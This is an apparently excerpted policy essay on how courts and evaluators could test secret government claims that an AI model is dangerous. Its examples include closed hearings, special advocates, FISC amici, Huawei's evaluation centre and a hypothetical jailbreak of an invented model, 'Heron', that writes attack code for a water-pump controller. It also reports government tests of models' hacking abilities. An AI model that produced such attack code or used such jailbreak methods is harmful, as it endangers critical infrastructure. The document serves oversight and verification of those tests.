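The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers review and undo takeovers, and AI is one of the 17 sectors in which buyers must report certain deals. Judges have held closed hearings in at least two challenges to forced sales under the act.

In the earlier case, *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024), an investment company founded by Russian businessmen challenged an order to sell Upp, a regional broadband provider. The judge excluded the company and its lawyers from a closed session, where two special advocates represented it. The company lost, and in November 2025 the Court of Appeal also rejected its claim to full compensation, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*.

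The later case is closer to an AI developer's position because it depended on what a product could do. FTDI, a company registered in Glasgow, designs chips for USB connections. In December 2021 a holding company controlled by JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed private equity firm, bought 80.2 percent of it. According to Butcher (2025), in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, officials first told the owner they were worried that FTDI's technology would go to China. In August 2024 they added that the firm's ownership "could be used to disrupt" critical national infrastructure, and linked to a website listing 13 broad sectors.

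FTDI and its owner replied that they couldn't find any British infrastructure that relied on the chips. They said FTDI had few British customers, couldn't manipulate a chip after selling it, and had competitors selling equivalents at similar prices. They asked for the gist of the concern, but officials gave no more detail. In November 2024 the minister ordered a sale, although the Treasury had disagreed with the other departments. By then the infrastructure risk was the only reason for the order, because officials had concluded that the technology risk did not justify one.

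At a closed hearing in February 2025, Chamberlain ruled that the government did not have to add any detail. The full hearing followed in May, mostly in public. Butcher did not decide whether the *AF (No 3)* standard applied to a forced sale, because he thought the government had met it anyway. He took the company's replies as evidence that it had known enough to answer.

That inference is weak. A company will always reply to a one-sentence accusation, and much of this reply was a complaint that the company couldn't tell which infrastructure officials meant. Butcher had read the secret evidence and heard the special advocates on it, so he may have known that the reply happened to cover the right points. FTDI's owner can't find out, because the rest of Butcher's reasoning is in a closed judgment. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a letter saying that its model could be used to attack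 infrastructure, which is about as informative as the vague summary of the Heron jailbreak.

The act also requires an order to state the minister's reasons. A minister may leave secret reasons out of the company's copy, but here the original contained no more than the copy. Butcher called the wording "largely formulaic, uninformative" and held that it breached the act. He still upheld the order, because the minister's briefing papers showed that the minister did have reasons.

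The company could test the evidence more fully on a question that was not secret. It argued that officials had missed the six-month deadline for reviewing the deal, and the judges let its own lawyers cross-examine two officials in open court about what they had known in 2022. British judges rarely allow this when they review government decisions. The argument failed because the officials, though they had seen records of the takeover, were investigating a different Chinese buyer, but both sides had tested the facts. The special advocates handled the question of whether anyone could use a USB chip to disrupt a power station, and they could not ask FTDI's engineers about it.

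### The advocates' complaints

Special advocates can talk freely to the excluded party until they read the secret evidence. After that, they need permission. According to the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), in practice they send their question to the government's lawyers, who can approve it without involving the court, and someone always checks it for secrets. The opposing lawyers therefore know what the advocate wants to ask. The party and its lawyers can still send the advocate confidential messages.

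In 2011, when ministers proposed extending closed hearings, the advocates also complained that they had no practical way to call their own evidence. Ten years later, 33 of them sent Ouseley's review a joint submission, which UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced. Ouseley found that the 2013 act was achieving its aims and that most of the fears Parliament had heard about it had not come true, but he still made 20 recommendations. His terms of reference did not let him ask whether closed hearings should exist.

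Ministers took 18 months to respond to Ouseley's proposed procedural changes. In April 2024, before the response came, 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) says they were most of the special advocates practicing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In May, the government accepted many of Ouseley's changes and refused four. The advocates who had stopped taking cases kept to their decision, according to an article on UK Human Rights Blog (2024).

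Ouseley wanted special advocates to be able to attend settlement talks. The government refused, saying that such talks deal with open matters and happen in places unsuitable for people who know secrets. This refusal would matter a good deal in a dispute over an AI model. Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended the June 2026 order by negotiation. In a similar dispute in Britain, an AI company would bargain over its safeguards without the only person on its side who knew what the government had found.

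A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers distinguishes the unfairness inherent in closed hearings from the avoidable unfairness caused by poor support for the advocates. An incident in January 2026 was an example of the avoidable kind. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo prisoner who is suing the British government over MI5 and MI6's alleged complicity in his torture by the CIA. She had worked on a similar case that settled in July 2025, and its secret files were still in her office safe, though she had twice asked officials to collect them. In two hearings that autumn, she used the files to argue that the government should search more widely for documents, and Chamberlain ruled in her favor.

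MI6 then pressed for the files. On January 20 a government security officer emailed Toney that a team would come that day. She replied 23 minutes later that she was out and that nobody was to take her notes. The team had already set off and did not see her reply. One member came from the unit that was representing the government against her client. The team opened the safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. An MI6 lawyer had meanwhile suggested reporting her to her vetting officer and her professional regulator.

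In June, Chamberlain found no basis for suspecting Toney. He did not think MI6 had acted for an improper purpose, and he held that the entry was lawful because staff at her office had let the team in. But he criticized the government on five points, including its suggestion that it owned the advocates' notes and its failure to protect confidential material. The head of the government's legal service called the episode "a collective failure" and apologized. Toney got her files back after 17 days. Chamberlain is waiting to see a new protocol for handling such files before deciding whether the court should do anything more.

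He also held that special advocates need permission, from the court or from whoever supplied the documents, to use secret material from one case in another. This would limit what an advocate could do for AI companies. Suppose officials dismiss a jailbreak of one company's model as minor in a closed hearing, and a year later call a similar jailbreak of another company's model intolerable. An advocate who had worked on both cases would be the only person on the companies' side able to spot the inconsistency, but would need permission to use it. Judges may well give it, as Chamberlain says he would have done for Toney.

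### Canada and the European Union

Canada formally adopted special advocates in 2008 for immigration cases that depend on security evidence, after its Supreme Court found the previous procedure unconstitutional. In June 2024 Parliament passed Bill C-70, a law against foreign interference that also created a standard procedure for federal court cases in which someone challenges a federal decision and the government relies on sensitive information. The judge can appoint a special counsel to protect the interests of the excluded party, and must give that party a summary that leaves out anything harmful to disclose. After seeing the evidence, the special counsel needs the judge's permission to discuss it with the party. The judge can rely on evidence that the summary does not mention.

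The procedure is attractive to an AI developer because it already exists and does not depend on which statute an agency used. A Canadian company facing an order against its model would not have to persuade a judge to create a procedure, as KindHearts did. But the summary is weaker than the British gist, because the judge must leave out anything that would damage security, even if the company needs it.

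The European Union's Court of Justice has focused on what the government must prove. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on a sanctions list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters in 2001. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*, the court held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis. Authorities can keep evidence from the person for security reasons, but if they won't show it to the judges either, the judges must decide without it. Several allegations against Kadi were specific enough, but the authorities had produced no evidence for them, and he won.

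In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, also in 2013, a dual French and Algerian citizen challenged Britain's refusal to let him in. He had special advocates, but the court held that he must still be told the essence of the grounds for the refusal. Officials could withhold evidence only if they proved that disclosing it would harm security. This right comes from EU law, so it no longer applies against the British government, but a company could still invoke it against an EU government.

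Under *Kadi II*, a court in a jailbreak dispute would have to find a solid factual basis for the claim that the model is dangerous. It could hardly accept the claim alone and would want to see the test behind it.

### What either lawyer could do with a jailbreak claim

Suppose the agency in the Heron case hands over the whole file. The file records 200 attempts to get attack code for a water-pump controller and marks 140 as successes. The laboratory counted an attempt as a success if the code changed a setting on a simulated controller, but someone had switched off the simulator's password check, which every real controller has.

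An engineer who knew such equipment would probably notice this quickly, but a lawyer would see 140 rows marked "success." If the lawyer asked the laboratory's witness whether the simulator was realistic, the witness might sincerely say yes.

Cleared counsel can't describe the file to Heron's engineers, but they could partly get round this by asking what usually goes wrong when a laboratory scores attack code, which reveals very little. Someone would surely mention badly configured simulators, and the lawyer could then check the file for that problem. General questions help here because many mistakes in testing models are common. They were less useful to a Guantánamo lawyer, because the allegations were about one man's movements and acquaintances.

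A special advocate would need permission even to ask the general question. The best remedy is to prepare the advocate before the file arrives. Heron's engineers could spend a few days teaching the advocate how such tests work and draw up a list of things to demand, starting with the exact model version, the settings, the scoring rule and the raw output. They could keep sending suggestions afterwards, but they wouldn't know which ones mattered. An advocate with a good list would probably catch the password check. A flaw peculiar to that laboratory would be much harder to catch, and neither a cleared lawyer nor a special advocate could find out whether the attack still works after a fix unless someone ran it.

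Lawyers are better suited to evidence about likely harm. If officials say that a foreign group has the jailbreak, a lawyer can ask how they know, how many people passed the story along and whether any of them had a reason to invent it. Experienced special advocates have spent years asking such questions in cases against terrorism suspects. So a court might have a lawyer test the intelligence and someone else, such as an independent adviser or a member of the developer's own staff, check the experiment.

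A developer's staff are sometimes eligible to read classified evidence. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance allowed it to support classified national security projects, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Defense Department granted the clearance when the company's restrictions on military use were already in place. Some Anthropic employees might therefore be able to read a classified file about Claude, and an agency that said nobody at the company could be trusted would have to explain why the government had decided otherwise.

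A facility clearance only makes a company eligible for classified work. Each employee still needs a personal clearance, and working on a defense project does not give them a need to know the government's case against their employer. An engineer who read the file would also know how the attack worked but be unable to tell the colleagues writing the new safety classifier. The agency could authorize the engineer to pass on the fix, and it should want the fix made anyway.

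Judges may not accept past trust as a reason to give someone access to secret evidence. In 2026 the English High Court considered a request from a former senior military officer to see the most restricted evidence at a public inquiry about Afghanistan. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* reports that the judge refused to set up a confidentiality ring, a small group of named people who may read the evidence but must keep it to themselves.

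### Who can get a clearance

In the United States, the government decides who gets a clearance, even when it is the opposing party in the case. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should be reluctant to second-guess officials who refuse one. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several large firms whose work he objected to, including Perkins Coie and WilmerHale. Trial judges struck down four of his orders against law firms that year, and the government appealed. He also revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, but a judge temporarily blocked the revocation in December 2025.

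The judges' rulings give lawyers some protection against open retaliation, but less against delay or a revocation for which officials give a plausible reason. A company whose lawyer loses a clearance halfway through a case has to start again with someone who hasn't read the file. A court can reduce the risk by putting the terms of access into its own order, as Hogan did for the Guantánamo lawyers. Britain's advocates face a similar problem, as the threat to report Toney to her vetting officer showed, but there neither the excluded party nor its own lawyers need a clearance.

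A small developer in the United States has little chance of getting its own staff cleared in time. To get a facility clearance, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it, generally because of a contract that requires access to secrets, and investigators look at its owners and senior managers. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, while the June 2026 order lasted 18 days. A startup's realistic option is to hire a law firm that already has cleared lawyers, if it can afford one and a judge lets them see the file.

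Foreign developers are worse off because American agencies rarely clear non-citizens and restrict clearances for companies under foreign ownership or control. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI could still hire cleared American lawyers, as the Guantánamo prisoners and Ibrahim did, but its engineers could not join them. The company would also have to show enough presence or property in the United States to claim constitutional rights. Special advocates suit such a company better, since the British courts gave them to a firm controlled by Chinese state-backed investors without asking whether anyone at the firm was trustworthy. A large developer with cleared staff would therefore probably prefer the American arrangement, while a small or foreign developer would probably prefer the British one.

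If an open-source model's developers are volunteers in several countries, there may be no company to sue the government, hire cleared counsel or choose a special advocate. Whoever hosts the files might have to bring the case instead, and might know little about how the model works. But anyone can download and run an open-source model, so the government can't withhold it. A cleared lawyer who knew the attack could have a cleared laboratory try it on a downloaded copy without the developers' permission or help.

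## Independent advisers appointed by the court

Cleared counsel and special advocates both work for the company's side, but a judge can also appoint an adviser who works for the court. American lawyers call this adviser an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), a term they also use for the much more common outsiders who file briefs to persuade the judges.

Anthropic's case in Washington attracted many ordinary amici. According to the D.C. Circuit docket, the first group asked to join on March 12, 2026, three days after the company sued. Later groups included 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and ethicists, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In April the judges granted eight requests and refused one, from a person who had sent a single page.

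TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) shows what an ordinary amicus has to work with. TechNet and three other associations argued from social media posts by Trump and Hegseth, the procurement statutes, and their members' trouble in working out whether they had to remove Claude from products they sell to the government. Judges may well need to hear this from contractors. But ordinary amici can't read anything the government withholds, so they can't point out flaws in how a secret test was run. At most, they can explain in public how tests of models usually go wrong, which a judge could use as a checklist when reading the withheld file alone.

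A cleared amicus has a security clearance, reads the secret file and advises the court about it without representing anyone. American judges have used cleared amici most in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

### The surveillance court's panel

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may carry out certain kinds of surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its eleven members are federal trial judges chosen by the Chief Justice, and a three-judge Court of Review sits above them. The government applies in secret, without telling the person it wants to watch, so for decades the judges usually heard only its side. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the court had secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015 Congress gave the court a panel of advisers.

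The rules are in section 1803(i) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, headed *Designation of judges*:

1. The presiding judges of the two courts choose at least five people who know about privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. All of them must be eligible to read classified information.
2. The court must appoint at least one panel member when it thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate. Since 2024 it must also do so when it reviews the government's plans under Section 702, which let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate order for each target. It can skip the appointment if that would cause undue delay.
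3. In any other case the court may appoint whomever it likes, including an organization. The statute gives technical expertise as one reason to do so.
4. The adviser sees the application, the relevant precedents and whatever else the court considers relevant. The government does not have to hand over privileged material, and the judges may still talk to the government without the adviser.
5. The adviser must stick to the issues that the court has specified.
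6. The adviser cannot appeal. If the court refuses an application, the government can go to the Court of Review. If the court approves one over the adviser's objections, the case goes up only if the court itself decides to refer a legal question.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people. Six are lawyers, two of whom joined in February 2026. The other four are technologists, including Robert T. Lee, who leads digital forensics work at the SANS Institute, a security training organization.

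A standing panel's main advantage is speed, because its members get their clearances before any dispute begins. On January 17, 2025, the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to renew Section 702 surveillance for another year. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that two advisers were at work four days later and filed their brief three weeks after that. Even this timetable would have been too slow for the June 2026 order, which lasted 18 days.

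Appointments are rare. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, when the court received 352 applications besides the Section 702 plans. The office counts two advisers on the same case as two appointments, so advisers took part in at most seven proceedings. None of the four technologists was appointed that year. The judges never found that an appointment would be inappropriate, but they only have to consider this after deciding that a legal question is novel or significant, and nobody counts the questions they thought were routine.

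### What the advisers have changed

The advisers' clearest success came in 2018, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was reviewing the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications. The court appointed Amy Jeffress and Jonathan Cedarbaum as advisers. Its *Order Appointing Additional Amicus Curiae* (2018) added a third lawyer at Jeffress's request, after the Justice Department had confirmed his eligibility for Top Secret material. That October, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's rules were unlawful. He adopted a remedy the advisers had proposed, requiring agents to write down why a search for an American was justified before reading the results. The government appealed, lost in 2019 on a related point about record-keeping, and rewrote the rules.

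The court rejected its advisers' argument in another case that began the same year. The FBI wanted to watch a target's "facilities," a word that can cover a phone number. The adviser David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, and Ben Johnson, a technologist and former National Security Agency computer scientist, urged the court to read the word narrowly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Rosemary Collyer preferred its ordinary, broad meaning and granted the application in March 2020, about 15 months after the FBI's first draft. The public version of her opinion blacks out the definition that Kris and Johnson proposed, so outsiders can't judge whether she was right to reject it.

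In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique, because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using the "facilities" in question. ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced that the court had appointed an adviser in the case but did not describe the adviser's arguments. A month later the court rejected parts of the National Security Agency's and CIA's rules for a new program against drug trafficking (ODNI, 2025). The agencies tightened the rules and won approval in April. Jeffress and another lawyer had advised on that case too and may have helped, but the official summary doesn't mention them.

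All of these were mainly disputes about law. Whether Heron writes working attack code is a question of fact, and the panel has helped the court much less with those. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The court had not appointed an adviser, and the duty to appoint one would not have exposed the errors, because it depends on whether the legal question is new, not on whether the evidence is weak.

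### The 2024 changes and the lapse of Section 702

In April 2024 Congress tried to fix this kind of failure by requiring the court to have at least one attorney review each government application to target an American. The attorney must write an analysis of whether the evidence is sufficient, what its weaknesses are and whether the court should approve the application. For AI cases, this reviewer would be a better template than the amicus, but the reviewer would have to be an engineer.

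The same law gave the amici more cases by requiring the Section 702 appointments, but it also restricted their work. It generally gave the court no more than 60 days to rule in those cases, confined advisers to the issues the court specifies, and narrowed the privacy arguments listed among their tasks to those that protect Americans. The limit on issues mostly wrote existing practice into law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already specified the issues for the adviser in its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2015) and *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020).

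Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. The panel of advisers still exists because its rules are in another part of the surveillance act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), surveillance that the court has already approved can continue until the approval expires. The Brennan Center for Justice calculates that this will happen on March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress does nothing before then, there will be no more Section 702 cases in which the court has a duty to appoint advisers.

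Congress had not settled the question by early December. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats want to renew the power before the new Congress takes office, over the objections of privacy advocates. The argument is mostly about whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications, and the advisers are a side issue. The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would raise the panel's minimum size from five to eight, which the current list of ten already meets. Party leaders in each chamber would send the judges at least six names. The judges would have to give the highest preference to those names and to people recommended by members of the government's privacy board, and tell Congress when they chose anyone else. This would make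 it harder for judges to pick only people they are comfortable with, but it would let politicians draw up the lists.

### Experts and special masters

Ordinary federal trial judges have two other ways to get help. One is Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge appoint an expert witness, either nominated by the parties or chosen by the judge. The expert must tell the parties their findings, and either side can question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them at trial. In most civil cases, the judge decides how the parties split the cost.

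These rules make the expert's work easy to check, but they suit secret evidence badly, since an expert who reports findings to the company may reveal that evidence. A judge would have to limit the report to an unclassified version and let only cleared lawyers ask about the rest. Judges also seldom appoint such experts. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, about a fifth of the federal trial judges who answered had ever done so. The process can also be slow. In the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, a judge appointed four scientists in 1996 and received their report about two years later.

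A special master does some of the judge's work, such as holding hearings or sorting through documents, and then recommends findings. Either side can object, and the judge normally decides disputed facts afresh. A 1988 D.C. Circuit decision is a good precedent for appointing a master with a security clearance. A newspaper had asked for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the trial judge appointed a master to sample and summarize thousands of pages of classified documents. The government objected, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the appointment.

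Ten years later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, canceled the appointment of a master. A trial judge had asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to hear a dispute between Microsoft and the Justice Department over bundling a web browser with Windows, and to propose findings of fact and law. The appeals court ruled that the case's complexity did not justify handing the judge's central task to someone else. Appointing a master to organize a secret file and run tests on a model would therefore be legally safer than appointing one to decide whether the model is dangerous.

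The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act creates a further problem because it sends cases straight to the D.C. Circuit. Appeals courts' rules let them appoint masters only for matters "ancillary" to a case, and whether a jailbreak works may be the central question. TikTok asked the same court to appoint a master, but the court never ruled on this point.

### What an adviser would need to test a model

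If a judge appointed an engineer with a security clearance to advise on the Heron file, the engineer would probably notice from reading it that the laboratory had switched off the simulator's password check. To do more than review the file, the engineer would need things that the surveillance court's panel never gets, starting with the model itself.

An adviser has to test the model as it was when the order was issued. Anthropic put a new safety classifier on Fable 5 within 18 days of the June 2026 order. An adviser who tried the jailbreak on the public service a month later would have found it blocked, and would not have learned whether the order was justified at the time. So the judge should start by ordering the company to keep a copy of the old model with its old safeguards.

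The adviser also needs somewhere to run the copy of the model. If the prompts are classified, typing them into the developer's website would reveal them to the developer, so the copy has to run on a computer system approved for secrets, which the government will probably own. The developer would then have to give its weights, the trade secret it guards most closely, to the side it is suing, unless an agency already has the model. An order allowing only the adviser to use the copy, and requiring its deletion afterwards, would reduce the risk of the government misusing the weights.

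Testing an attack that takes six messages need not cost much in computing. If Heron really wrote attack code 70 percent of the time, the chance of seeing six or fewer successes in 20 attempts would be about 1 in 4,000, so a short test could expose a badly inflated figure. Comparing Heron with its rivals takes longer. If a rival succeeds 2 percent of the time, an adviser needs 149 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success. The adviser can load open-weight rivals onto the secure system, but the owners of closed models aren't parties to the case and would have to agree to supply them. The adviser should also spend as much effort adapting the prompts to the rivals as the laboratory spent on Heron, because otherwise the comparison will favor the government.

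The adviser also needs permission to ask questions. The surveillance court's advisers may consult other panel members if the court agrees, but the rules make no provision for questioning the target, who is not supposed to know about the surveillance. An AI company, however, knows that the government has accused it. The adviser could ask its engineers which settings affect the results, or what their logs for May contain, once the judge had checked that the question revealed no secrets. In Britain, the government's lawyers see a special advocate's questions first, but a judge could exempt the adviser from this. The adviser should also be able to question the laboratory, especially about tests left out of the file.

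### A friend without a client

The most common objection to an amicus is that the adviser has no duty to the company. The adviser may agree with the government or ignore the company's best argument, and can't appeal. This weakness arises because federal courts may only hear disputes between parties with something at stake. In *Introducing a Public Advocate into the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's Courts*, the Congressional Research Service doubted that a public advocate who had suffered no injury could ask a court for relief, and thought an adviser who only offered views would be legally safer.

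But that reasoning hardly applies to a dispute over a model, because the developer has been injured and is already in court. It can appeal by itself, although without knowing what the adviser told the judge. Having no client can also make the adviser more credible. A judge knows that the developer's cleared counsel would keep quiet if they found that the jailbreak was worse than the agency claimed. An adviser has no such reason to be selective, so the judge is more likely to believe one who says that the laboratory's test was worthless.

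Advisers also depend on the judge to invite them. Judges who are confident about a technical file are the least likely to ask for help, though they may well need it most. In the 2024 law, Congress made appointing advisers the normal practice for one class of cases and required judges to make a finding if they departed from it. Congress could address the problem by doing the same whenever an agency relies on secret technical evidence against a product.

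Another complaint is that people with clearances tend to be former officials. Kris and Johnson, both former officials, argued against the FBI's position in 2020. That is only one case, but people who have worked inside an agency also learn where its files tend to contain errors. The government's control over clearances is also less of a problem for a standing panel than for the company's own lawyers, because officials would have to approve the panel's members before knowing which cases those members would advise on.

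Advisers on AI may have the opposite conflict of interest. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them, and may own shares in those companies. An adviser from a rival company would also see a detailed account of a competitor's weakness. University researchers and security specialists with no such ties would be better. Some of the surveillance court's technologists might already be able to judge attack code, though perhaps not how a laboratory had prompted the model.

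The June surveillance bill would not extend the panel to other courts. A judge can appoint an engineer without a new statute, but would have to find one during the lawsuit and wait for a security clearance. A standing list of cleared engineers for AI cases would remove that delay. To be much use, the advisers would also need a secure system for running models. The surveillance court's panel has never needed one because its members mostly argue about law.

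## Repeat testing by cleared evaluators and auditors

Testing laboratories already have engineers, secure computers and sometimes the model itself, which a court's adviser would need weeks to assemble. Several governments run such laboratories, and six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### What a second team needs

Suppose a second laboratory wants to check the finding that Heron, the invented model, wrote working attack code in 140 of 200 attempts. It could start by repeating the test exactly, which requires the same build of Heron, safeguards, prompts, limits on time and computing, and rule for counting a success. If it also gets about 70 percent, the first laboratory probably reported its numbers honestly.

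A second team that repeats the test exactly will copy any mistakes in its design, such as the simulator's switched-off password check, so the repeat can't reveal them. The team should then run the test its own way, with its own simulator and scoring rule. It could start by regrading the 140 saved outputs, which takes a few days of reading and no access to the model.

Developers often keep changing a model under the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also got through a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. If an agency names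 only the model, the second team could easily test the wrong version.

The institute also counts partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. In a dispute about whether one model is unusually dangerous, these counts are more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

The second team should then write a secret report and a public one. They could divide the matter like this:

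| Part of the test | Secret version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact build and settings | Name, date, and whether the safeguards were on |
| Method | Prompts and scripts | Number of attempts, time and computing allowed |
| Scoring | Every output with its grade | The rule in general terms |
| Comparison | The rivals' outputs | Names and success rates of the rivals |
| Disagreement | Each side's full argument | What the experts disagreed about, and their fields |

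### The Commerce Department's own testers

CAISI ran the only publicly known government test of Fable 5's safeguards. Its researchers reviewed them before the department lifted the June 2026 order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. CAISI was well placed to do this because the government had reviewed Amazon's report with Anthropic.

CAISI doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it belongs to the department whose secretary signed the order, so its researchers would have found it awkward to report that he had overreacted. Judging by Anthropic's account, they came close to saying so, since they praised the old safeguards as well as the new. But CAISI has halted its public reports, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for its opinion before June 12.

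Testing a fix is also easier than testing the original claim. Tom's Hardware points out that the new classifier recognizes the request Amazon's researchers used, but Fable 5 itself can still find the vulnerabilities. A second team would learn more by spending a few days rewording the request than by repeating it.

In June, Anthropic promised the government access, staff and computing power that should make repeat tests much faster. Those resources won't determine who does the testing when the government makes the accusation.

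The National Security Agency has the same problem. In June an executive order required agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, act as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

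A government-funded center is well placed to check what a company says about its model, but poorly placed to check an accusation by the agency that funds it. The simplest remedy would be to pick a center with a different sponsor. For example, an Energy Department laboratory could check a claim by the Pentagon.

### Publishing the result without the exploit

The AI Security Institute is also a government body, but it publishes a good deal. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as the control,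 failed every time.

Outsiders can learn a lot from these details. The control model's results show that the network was not trivially easy to hack, and the number of attempts rules out luck. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. None of these numbers would help anyone break into a real company.

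The institute also disclosed that its own setup error had given the model a head start in the test and that nobody was defending the network. An agency trying to justify a ban has much less reason to disclose such weaknesses. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the models still holds, although the absolute result is less impressive than it looks.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during these tests, so the tests measure what the models can do, not how easily a member of the public could get them to do it. The dispute over Fable 5 was about the latter. A second team checking such a claim would have to run the test with the safeguards on, and probably also with them off, to see how close the jailbreak brings the model to what it can do without safeguards.

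The security firm Irregular also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "elite". Both laboratories found the newer model much better at hacking, but Irregular's results make it look less capable than a perfect score on one network does. Since each laboratory designed its own tasks, a mistake like Heron's password check is unlikely to have affected both.

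The institute might have been the best second team for the June dispute, because it was already evaluating both models when the order cut off its access. Exempting allied governments' testers from such orders would weaken security very little.

### The Huawei centre

Britain has also tried letting the suspected company own the laboratory. Huawei, a Chinese firm that supplies equipment for British phone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire in 2010 under an agreement with the government. In 2013 a parliamentary committee doubted that the centre was independent enough. According to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff, or failing that, to see oversight strengthened. Huawei continued to employ the staff, but the centre got an oversight board in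 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes a centre with 38 staff at the end of 2018. They needed the same clearance as intelligence officers, which typically took six months, and one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave. British security officials and Huawei's headquarters both inspected the centre's new building, and Huawei agreed that it could hold all of the company's source code. An AI developer and an agency would need a similar building that both trusted with their secrets.

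In 2018 the centre's engineers evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. Some were old flaws that persisted in newer versions. The NCSC described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, and the board said it could offer only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. The NCSC also said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

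Huawei gave the engineers source code, but its process for turning that code into finished software was so disorderly that they couldn't confirm the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei made progress, and in 2020 it supplied eight products whose finished software the centre could match to the source. An AI developer that gives evaluators a copy of its model will likewise have to show that the copy is the model the public was using.

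The board published its full analysis with no confidential annex, so the public could read all of this. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), cleared auditors from Ernst & Young also checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, but they did not assess the technical work. That year they noted that Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, which the board thought had done no harm.

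By testing Huawei's equipment, the centre could establish that it was badly made, and it found no sign of sabotage. Testing couldn't establish whether Beijing would one day order Huawei to help it spy. The centre's findings also didn't decide what happened to Huawei. The board had no input into the government's decisions on Huawei in 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). In July of that year the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products, because new American sanctions would make them harder to check.

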